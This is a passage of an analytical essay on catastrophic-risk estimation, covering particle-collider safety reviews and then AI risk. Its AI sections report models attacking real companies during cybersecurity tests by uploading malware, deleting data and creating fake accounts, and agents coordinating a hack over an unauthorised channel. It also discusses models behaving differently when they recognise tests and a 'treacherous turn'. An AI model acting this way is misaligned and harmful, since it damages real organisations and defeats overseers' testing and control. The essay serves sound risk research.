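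Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is 2 × 10^−8 over RHIC's planned ten years. With 6 billion people alive at the time, that meant up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, who helped derive the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But governments do the same multiplication whenever they calculate expected deaths, and it would be odd to stop when the possible harm is largest.

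For a standard, Kent turned to British rules on nuclear waste, which told operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million. Kent assumes that such an accident would kill about five people. The equivalent for 6 billion people is

10^−6 × 5 ÷ 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10^−15 per year.

This standard is far stricter than cost-benefit analysis. With 8 billion people and $7 million per life, a yearly risk of 10^−15 has an expected cost of $56 a year. A risk equal to Dar and colleagues' bound would have an expected cost of $112 million a year, which a treasury could weigh against the value of the research. Kent would tighten the standard to 10^−22 to account for future generations.

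Kent accepts that benefits count, and that the chance that a discovery in physics might one day save a great many lives could easily be more than 10^−15. But Kent objects that the laboratories called the risk negligible instead of making this case openly. Kent also rejects the "asteroid test" discussed at CERN and Brookhaven, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the roughly one-in-a-billion yearly chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally.

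Kent's most practical proposal is to agree on a risk limit before anyone plans a particular experiment, do the safety research well in advance, and involve experts who have no stake in the result. Even people who think a limit of 10^−15 is much too strict could accept this proposal.

### Reviewers and courts

Independent experts are hard to find. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had also co-written the black-hole study that the review relied on. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research.

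Johnson, a law professor, also describes how the case for safety changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN's 2003 review said that black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a respected physicist questioned the theory behind evaporation, and Giddings and Mangano's study followed in 2008. Johnson overstates the change when he says CERN stopped relying on evaporation, since the 2008 review still gives it as the first reason not to worry. In 2010 John Ellis, that review's lead author, told *Physics World* that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation.

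To Johnson, this history may suggest that the reviewers had decided on the answer in advance. It could also mean that scientists were responding properly to new ideas, and Ellis may only have meant that the cosmic-ray argument was already decisive. Either way, the 1999 assurance was wrong about what a collider could do, so it is a real example of argument failure.

A judge can't recalculate how fast a black hole would grow. In a 2021 article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, Johnson proposes that courts look instead at how the scientists produced their risk assessment. Judges would consider whether it rests on weak theory or careless scientific work, whether people were too ready to believe it or neglected the danger, whether the reviewers were independent, and whether anyone committed fraud.

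In Ord and colleagues' terms, the court would be estimating P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed. Judges have experience with conflicts of interest and careless work, so it makes sense to give them this task. But their estimate would leave out P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A biased committee can review a harmless experiment, and a court that considered only the committee might stop the experiment needlessly. The court would still need physicists, preferably from another field, to explain how many other things would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe.

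### Larger colliders

CERN has studied a possible successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, which could eventually collide protons at 100 trillion electronvolts, about seven times the LHC's design energy. After a physicist raised the question at a conference, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, checked whether the safety arguments about black holes would still hold at that energy. They ruled out stable, charged black holes but found a gap for uncharged ones in some theories with six dimensions. In those theories, a black hole would still need at least about 100,000 years to consume the Earth. Better data on the composition of cosmic rays could close the gap. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) relies on their study for its remarks on safety.

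CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes a safety policy that puts first the lives of people who are on the site or live nearby. The detailed plans focus on an electron-positron collider, and engineers will add the proton collider's requirements when they design it. There is still time to set a risk limit and appoint outside reviewers, as Kent recommended.

Recent work on vacuum decay is mostly reassuring. Measurements of the Higgs boson suggest that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, although this remains uncertain. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that starting the decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons with a total energy of around 500 joules, over 200 million times the energy of an LHC collision. A two-particle collision of any energy is extraordinarily unlikely to produce that arrangement.

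Strumia also speculates about a far more powerful machine that could create the arrangement on purpose, perhaps to extract energy from the vacuum. It would have to bring many particles together at once. Strumia finds that cosmic rays have never done this, so their long safe history would be no evidence that such a machine was safe.

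## Artificial intelligence: which smaller harms inform the extreme case

Unlike particle accelerators, artificial intelligence has already caused many small harms that researchers can study. How much they can learn from these harms about the risk of extinction depends on how the disaster would happen. People might misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ordinary use of AI might gradually damage the institutions that societies depend on. Or people might lose control of AI systems and be unable to stop or correct them. The table applies the same five conditions used for asteroids, eruptions, pandemics and nuclear war.

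| Condition | Misuse | Gradual damage to institutions | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller events occur | Cyberattacks: yes. Biological attacks: very few | Yes, all the time | Yes, mostly during tests |
| Same process produces small and extreme events | Cyberattacks: mostly. Biological attacks: partly | Only if the harms build up | Disputed |
| Stable enough to extrapolate | No | No | No |
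| Society survives failures and learns | Yes, except after the worst pandemics | Yes, unless the damage weakens its ability to learn | So far |
| Measures for small events help against large ones | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |

None of the three is stable enough to extrapolate. Astronomers can apply an old impact rate to the next century because the solar system changes slowly, but AI systems and the ways people use them change within months. Past incidents can still help people work out how a disaster might start and which precautions work, even if they can't be used to estimate its probability.

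### Misuse and the number of capable attackers

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by the American AI company Anthropic, describes an operation by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude models to do much of the hacking. It targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Spies were stealing data long before AI could help them, and defenders can respond much as they did then, by fixing software, limiting access and keeping backups. Existing risk registers also include cyberattacks.

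Cyberattacks are unlikely to cause human extinction. They kill people mainly by shutting down services people need. To cause a global catastrophe, an attack would probably have to cut off food, water or electricity for hundreds of millions of people for months. Governments can justify most cyber defences by the ordinary losses those defences prevent.

Biological weapons are the reverse case, because the route to extinction is clearer but there are hardly any small attacks to learn from. One reason is that few of the people who wanted to carry out such an attack had the skill, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests, and AI could change exactly that. Suppose 1,000 people in the world would release a deadly pathogen if they could, and one in 100,000 people like them has the necessary skill. The expected number of capable attackers is

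1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01.

If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 100, the expected number would be 10. We would expect a long history without attacks while the share was lower, so that history is not evidence about what would happen after the increase.

It is uncertain how much AI increases the risk of a biological attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on studies of more than 30 advanced systems. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, the report found that models' knowledge of biology goes well beyond that of someone with a PhD, and that AI agents are becoming useful for parts of biological design. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, so models' knowledge can improve much faster than the number of capable attackers grows. Masks and sewage monitoring would help against a pathogen whether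 or not its maker had used AI, so governments don't need to resolve this uncertainty before paying for them.

### Harms that build up

Researchers have usually pictured an AI catastrophe as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, gradually push society past a critical threshold. In the paper's main scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights together weaken society until it can't absorb a further shock.

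The rule that many small events don't amount to an existential catastrophe concerns independent events, such as road deaths. Kasirzadeh's account seems to conflict with this rule, and Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, says that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. But the harms Kasirzadeh describes interact, so the rule doesn't cover them. If manipulation makes people distrust the authorities, for example, a later cyberattack could do more damage.

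Whether harms build up depends on how fast society repairs them. As a simple illustration, suppose AI does 10 units of damage to institutions every year, and a share r of the existing damage heals each year. Damage then levels off at

10 / r.

Suppose AI incidents add 10 units of damage to a society each year, and the society collapses if the total reaches 50. If half of the existing damage heals each year, the total levels off at 20 units and the society is safe indefinitely. If only a tenth heals, the total heads towards 100 units and the society collapses in the seventh year. The yearly harm is the same in both cases, so an official who only counted incidents would see no difference between them.

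Courts, newspapers, universities and elections do much of this repair, and AI might damage them too. If repair slows as damage grows, a society could seem stable for years and then decline quickly, and extrapolating from the stable years would not predict it.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is a reason to measure recovery as well as harm, but it doesn't give a probability. The hardest part to establish is that the damage would be permanent. Societies have recovered from censorship, propaganda and economic collapse, and a badly damaged democracy is not an existential catastrophe if later generations can rebuild it. Governments can act on the individual harms without resolving that question, because fraud, discrimination and unlawful surveillance are already worth preventing. But a law that covers only single incidents, as California's does, would not address how these harms combine.

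### When Claude attacked real companies

Until recently, the argument about loss of control relied mostly on theory and artificial experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because an outside company that built the exercises had made a configuration error.

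The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. The model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional company. The model copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

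Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. Its researchers had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the target was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

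This is good evidence that mild and serious failures can have the same cause. Anthropic had seen both problems before, and it calls the new incidents more severe versions of known failures. Claude Fable 5, for example, had described price-fixing as unethical, then made excuses for doing it in a simulated business. An observer who took the price-fixing seriously could have predicted the kind of behaviour that followed, though not how far it would go. Anthropic's own tests before release did not show that the problem was this severe.

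The incidents are much weaker evidence about frequency. UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5 in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The table compares this with Anthropic's own searches.

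| Where researchers looked | Runs with harmful actions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | About 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 6 of about 141,000 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search, covering many kinds of work | 7 of about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |

The definitions of harm differ somewhat, and most runs in the largest group gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The rate of harm depends almost entirely on what people ask a model to do and what it can access, so no single figure for AI is equivalent to astronomers' yearly rate of asteroid impacts.

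The incidents also involved only one way people might lose control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to conceal anything and no cooperation between models. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about the risk of a system secretly planning to take power. But other companies' models may behave differently. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days.

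Some security specialists think little about these incidents is specific to AI. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that they were mainly failures of containment, and that the basic security practices of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* includes the objection that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Both points are fair. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But isolation can fail, as it did here, and a model can cause a disaster by recklessly pursuing an assigned task, even if it has no goals of its own. A far more capable system that was equally reckless could do far more harm.

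### Turning incidents into probabilities

Other industries learn from near misses by collecting reports of them. OpenAI's disclosure of an incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three similar incidents. Anthropic then asked other AI companies to search theirs. Voluntary searches can miss cases, though. Anthropic's first search overlooked a fourth incident, from January.

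Researchers also have to decide what counts as a near miss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating a model's attack on a simulated person as important evidence of a failure, rather than dismissing it because the model mentions a simulation. They recreated AISI's incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

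Probabilistic risk assessment can combine this kind of evidence. Engineers use it for nuclear plants and spacecraft, breaking an accident into steps and estimating the chance of each, much as Hellman did for nuclear war. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A tool combines the results into a report card.

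Anthropic's experiments show which steps incidents can help with. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way about 30% of the time. Suppose that isolation fails in one exercise in 1,000. The chance that a given exercise leads to a severely harmful action in the real world is then

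1/1,000 × 0.8 = 0.08%

for Mythos 5, and 0.03% for the newer models. The next step would be the chance that such an action grows into a catastrophe, and no incident so far provides data on that. Writing the calculation down at least makes it clear which number is a guess.

### Charging for near misses

Courts normally make careless companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives companies a reason to be careful. This doesn't work for the largest disasters, because no company could compensate the families of a million people and no insurer could cover the loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the uninsurable risk the developer had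 taken.

Suppose that releasing a system carries a one-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people. At $7 million per life, the expected loss is

1,000,000 × $7 million × 1/100,000 = $70 million.

Suppose also that the same fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that a court can deal with. To make the developer face the full risk, the damages after such an accident would have to include

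$70 million ÷ 1/10 = $700 million.

A developer who expected this would spend up to $70 million to remove the danger before release, whether or not it cared about catastrophes.

The proposal is a form of bridging, and it works only where small accidents usually come before the catastrophe. If the chance of a small accident were one in 10,000, the extra damages would have to be $700 billion, which would bankrupt almost any company. If a fault could cause only the catastrophe, there would be no smaller accident to sue over. A failed attack that harms nobody, like the worst one in AISI's tests, would not usually give anyone grounds to sue either. The court would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, which the risk assessment does not give. But even a rough charge would give developers more reason to take care than they have now, because the present charge for the largest disasters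 is close to zero.

### A record that goes out of date within months

The most obvious objection to learning from past incidents is that AI is changing too fast. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

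At that speed, evidence quickly goes out of date. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and seven months is enough time for almost two doublings. Even people who study AI progress for a living have trouble keeping up. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the forecast was much too low because a new model had reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours, though, so the evidence for changing the forecast was very uncertain.

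The measurements have weaknesses, but these weaknesses don't remove the objection. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

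A better reply is that AI may be progressing more slowly outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in those two fields, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on them. This eases worries about political manipulation, where success is hard to check, but does much less to ease worries about hacking, since hacking is largely programming and an attacker soon knows whether it has worked.

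Researchers could also track how behaviour changes from one model to the next, rather than look for a fixed rate. Anthropic did this for biased reasoning, scoring its models from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models had median scores of 5 to 7. Claude Mythos Preview scored 1, but its successor Mythos 5 scored 4, and the next two models scored 1 again. A forecast based on the improvement in Mythos Preview would have been wrong about Mythos 5, the model that caused the most serious incident. Such trends depend on developers' decisions as well as on technology. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 scored worse partly because the company left out some safety training, which it did partly because employees found the version without it much more usable.

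### Behaviour inside and outside tests

Most evidence about loss of control comes from tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses this problem. In one AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

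Suppose that a model does something harmful in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 96% of tests, the harmful rate that testers see is

(0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 10%) ≈ 1.4%.

In real use, the rate could be seven times as high. The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The error could also go the other way, because a model might behave worse when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation as an excuse for attacking. When Anthropic recreated the incident, its newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or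 because they are more aware of being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues' advice suggests treating harmful and good behaviour in tests differently. A harmful action is evidence of a problem even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, because a model can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety when the model has recognised the test. Real incidents avoid this difficulty only if the model had no reason to suspect a test. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions described everything as simulated, so even these are an imperfect guide to ordinary use.

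### A first failure that is also the last

Another objection is that a capable enough system might cause no small failures. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, and acts on those goals only once nobody can stop it. Until then, its record would be as spotless as a safe system's, so people couldn't use the record to tell the two apart. Loss of control would then resemble an accelerator disaster, with no smaller version to learn from.

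The usual reply is that capability increases gradually. For the first failure to be catastrophic, every earlier system with similar goals would have to realise that it should wait, and then manage to do so. Companies run millions of copies of many different models, and some of these would probably act too early and fail. The incidents of 2026 support this up to a point, since models broke rules in ways that people could detect long before those models could cause a catastrophe.

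The incidents showed recklessness, though, and a system that waits is being cautious. Developers also train new models to avoid the failures they find. This may remove the cause or only the visible signs, and the record would look the same either way. Anthropic expects that more capable models may recognise evaluations and behave better during them. So the claim that small failures will come first is plausible but rests on an argument, and any estimate has to include the chance that the argument is wrong, as it does for accelerators.

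### Will anyone act on the warnings?

Warnings help only if people respond to them. Anthropic calls the incidents of 2026 "valuable warning shots", and some organisations did change their practices. After its own incident, UK AISI stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By the start of October, about two months after reporting the incident, it could resume most testing. Anthropic added tests for the behaviour it had missed and said it would no longer trade safety training for usability in the same way.

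These responses were easy, and the organisations that made them already took the danger seriously. It is less clear that governments would respond to a warning that called for something difficult. Many of the policymakers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected improvement only after a disaster. People can also read the same event in opposite ways, as they do with nuclear false alarms. One reader of the Anthropic assessment may conclude that models are dangerous, and another that companies should configure their tests properly. Constellation Research asked in its title whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing.

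It also matters who gets to describe the warning. When METR reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the incidents, Anthropic has agreed to give METR much wider access, including to employees who may share confidential information. Aviation has long had the advantage of this sort of outside investigation. In AI, it would be worth more if it didn't depend on the company's consent.

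### Resilience, and the charge that it is not enough

If nobody can be sure which warnings will come, governments could prepare for harm whatever its source. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by how fast people and organisations change than by what the technology can do. They expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence, with alignment as only one. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central".

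Kapoor and Narayanan set out much of the background in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people should not think of AI as a separate species that may escape human control. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since the essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Resilience is the simplest form of bridging. A hospital that can work without its computers has some protection whether a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway AI system has shut them down. As with pandemics, ordinary losses can justify spending on resilience. For misuse and gradual damage, this is probably the best argument available.

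Critics think this approach understates the danger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been improving about twice as fast as before, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Mowshowitz thinks that full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, could be less than a year away, and that if it comes this quickly it would probably kill everyone. Backups such as a hospital's paper records would not help in that case. On this view, governments that treat AI as one more hazard will spend on repairing damage when they should be slowing or stopping the development of the most powerful systems.

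Part of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can check. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. If reviewers start to accept such papers, one of the main reasons for expecting a slower pace will no longer hold. The rest of the disagreement is about whether human institutions would still slow down a system much more capable than the people running them, and no present incident can settle that. Neither side needs to assume infinite stakes to argue for action, since economists such as Jones have argued for spending while counting only people now alive.

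### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of the focus on extinction worry that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They publicly registered their plans, then ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. All then answered questions about how much various AI risks worried them.

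Reading headlines about catastrophic risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

The result is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two dangers. But even if people can worry about both, parliaments have limited time and ministries have limited budgets. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read headlines, so they can't rule out competition for money or legislation. When Coleman and colleagues had people rank extinction against other public issues, it came near the bottom.

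Writers can also object to extinction stories without believing that they distract anyone. In *Big AI to humanity*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick (2026) thinks an AI catastrophe is much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from a malicious science-fiction machine. Butterick complains that such stories mainly express fear and don't point to realistic policy changes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't address that complaint. A minister who wanted public support for AI safety could appeal to the public's greater concern about immediate harms, and would lose little of that concern by also mentioning extinction.
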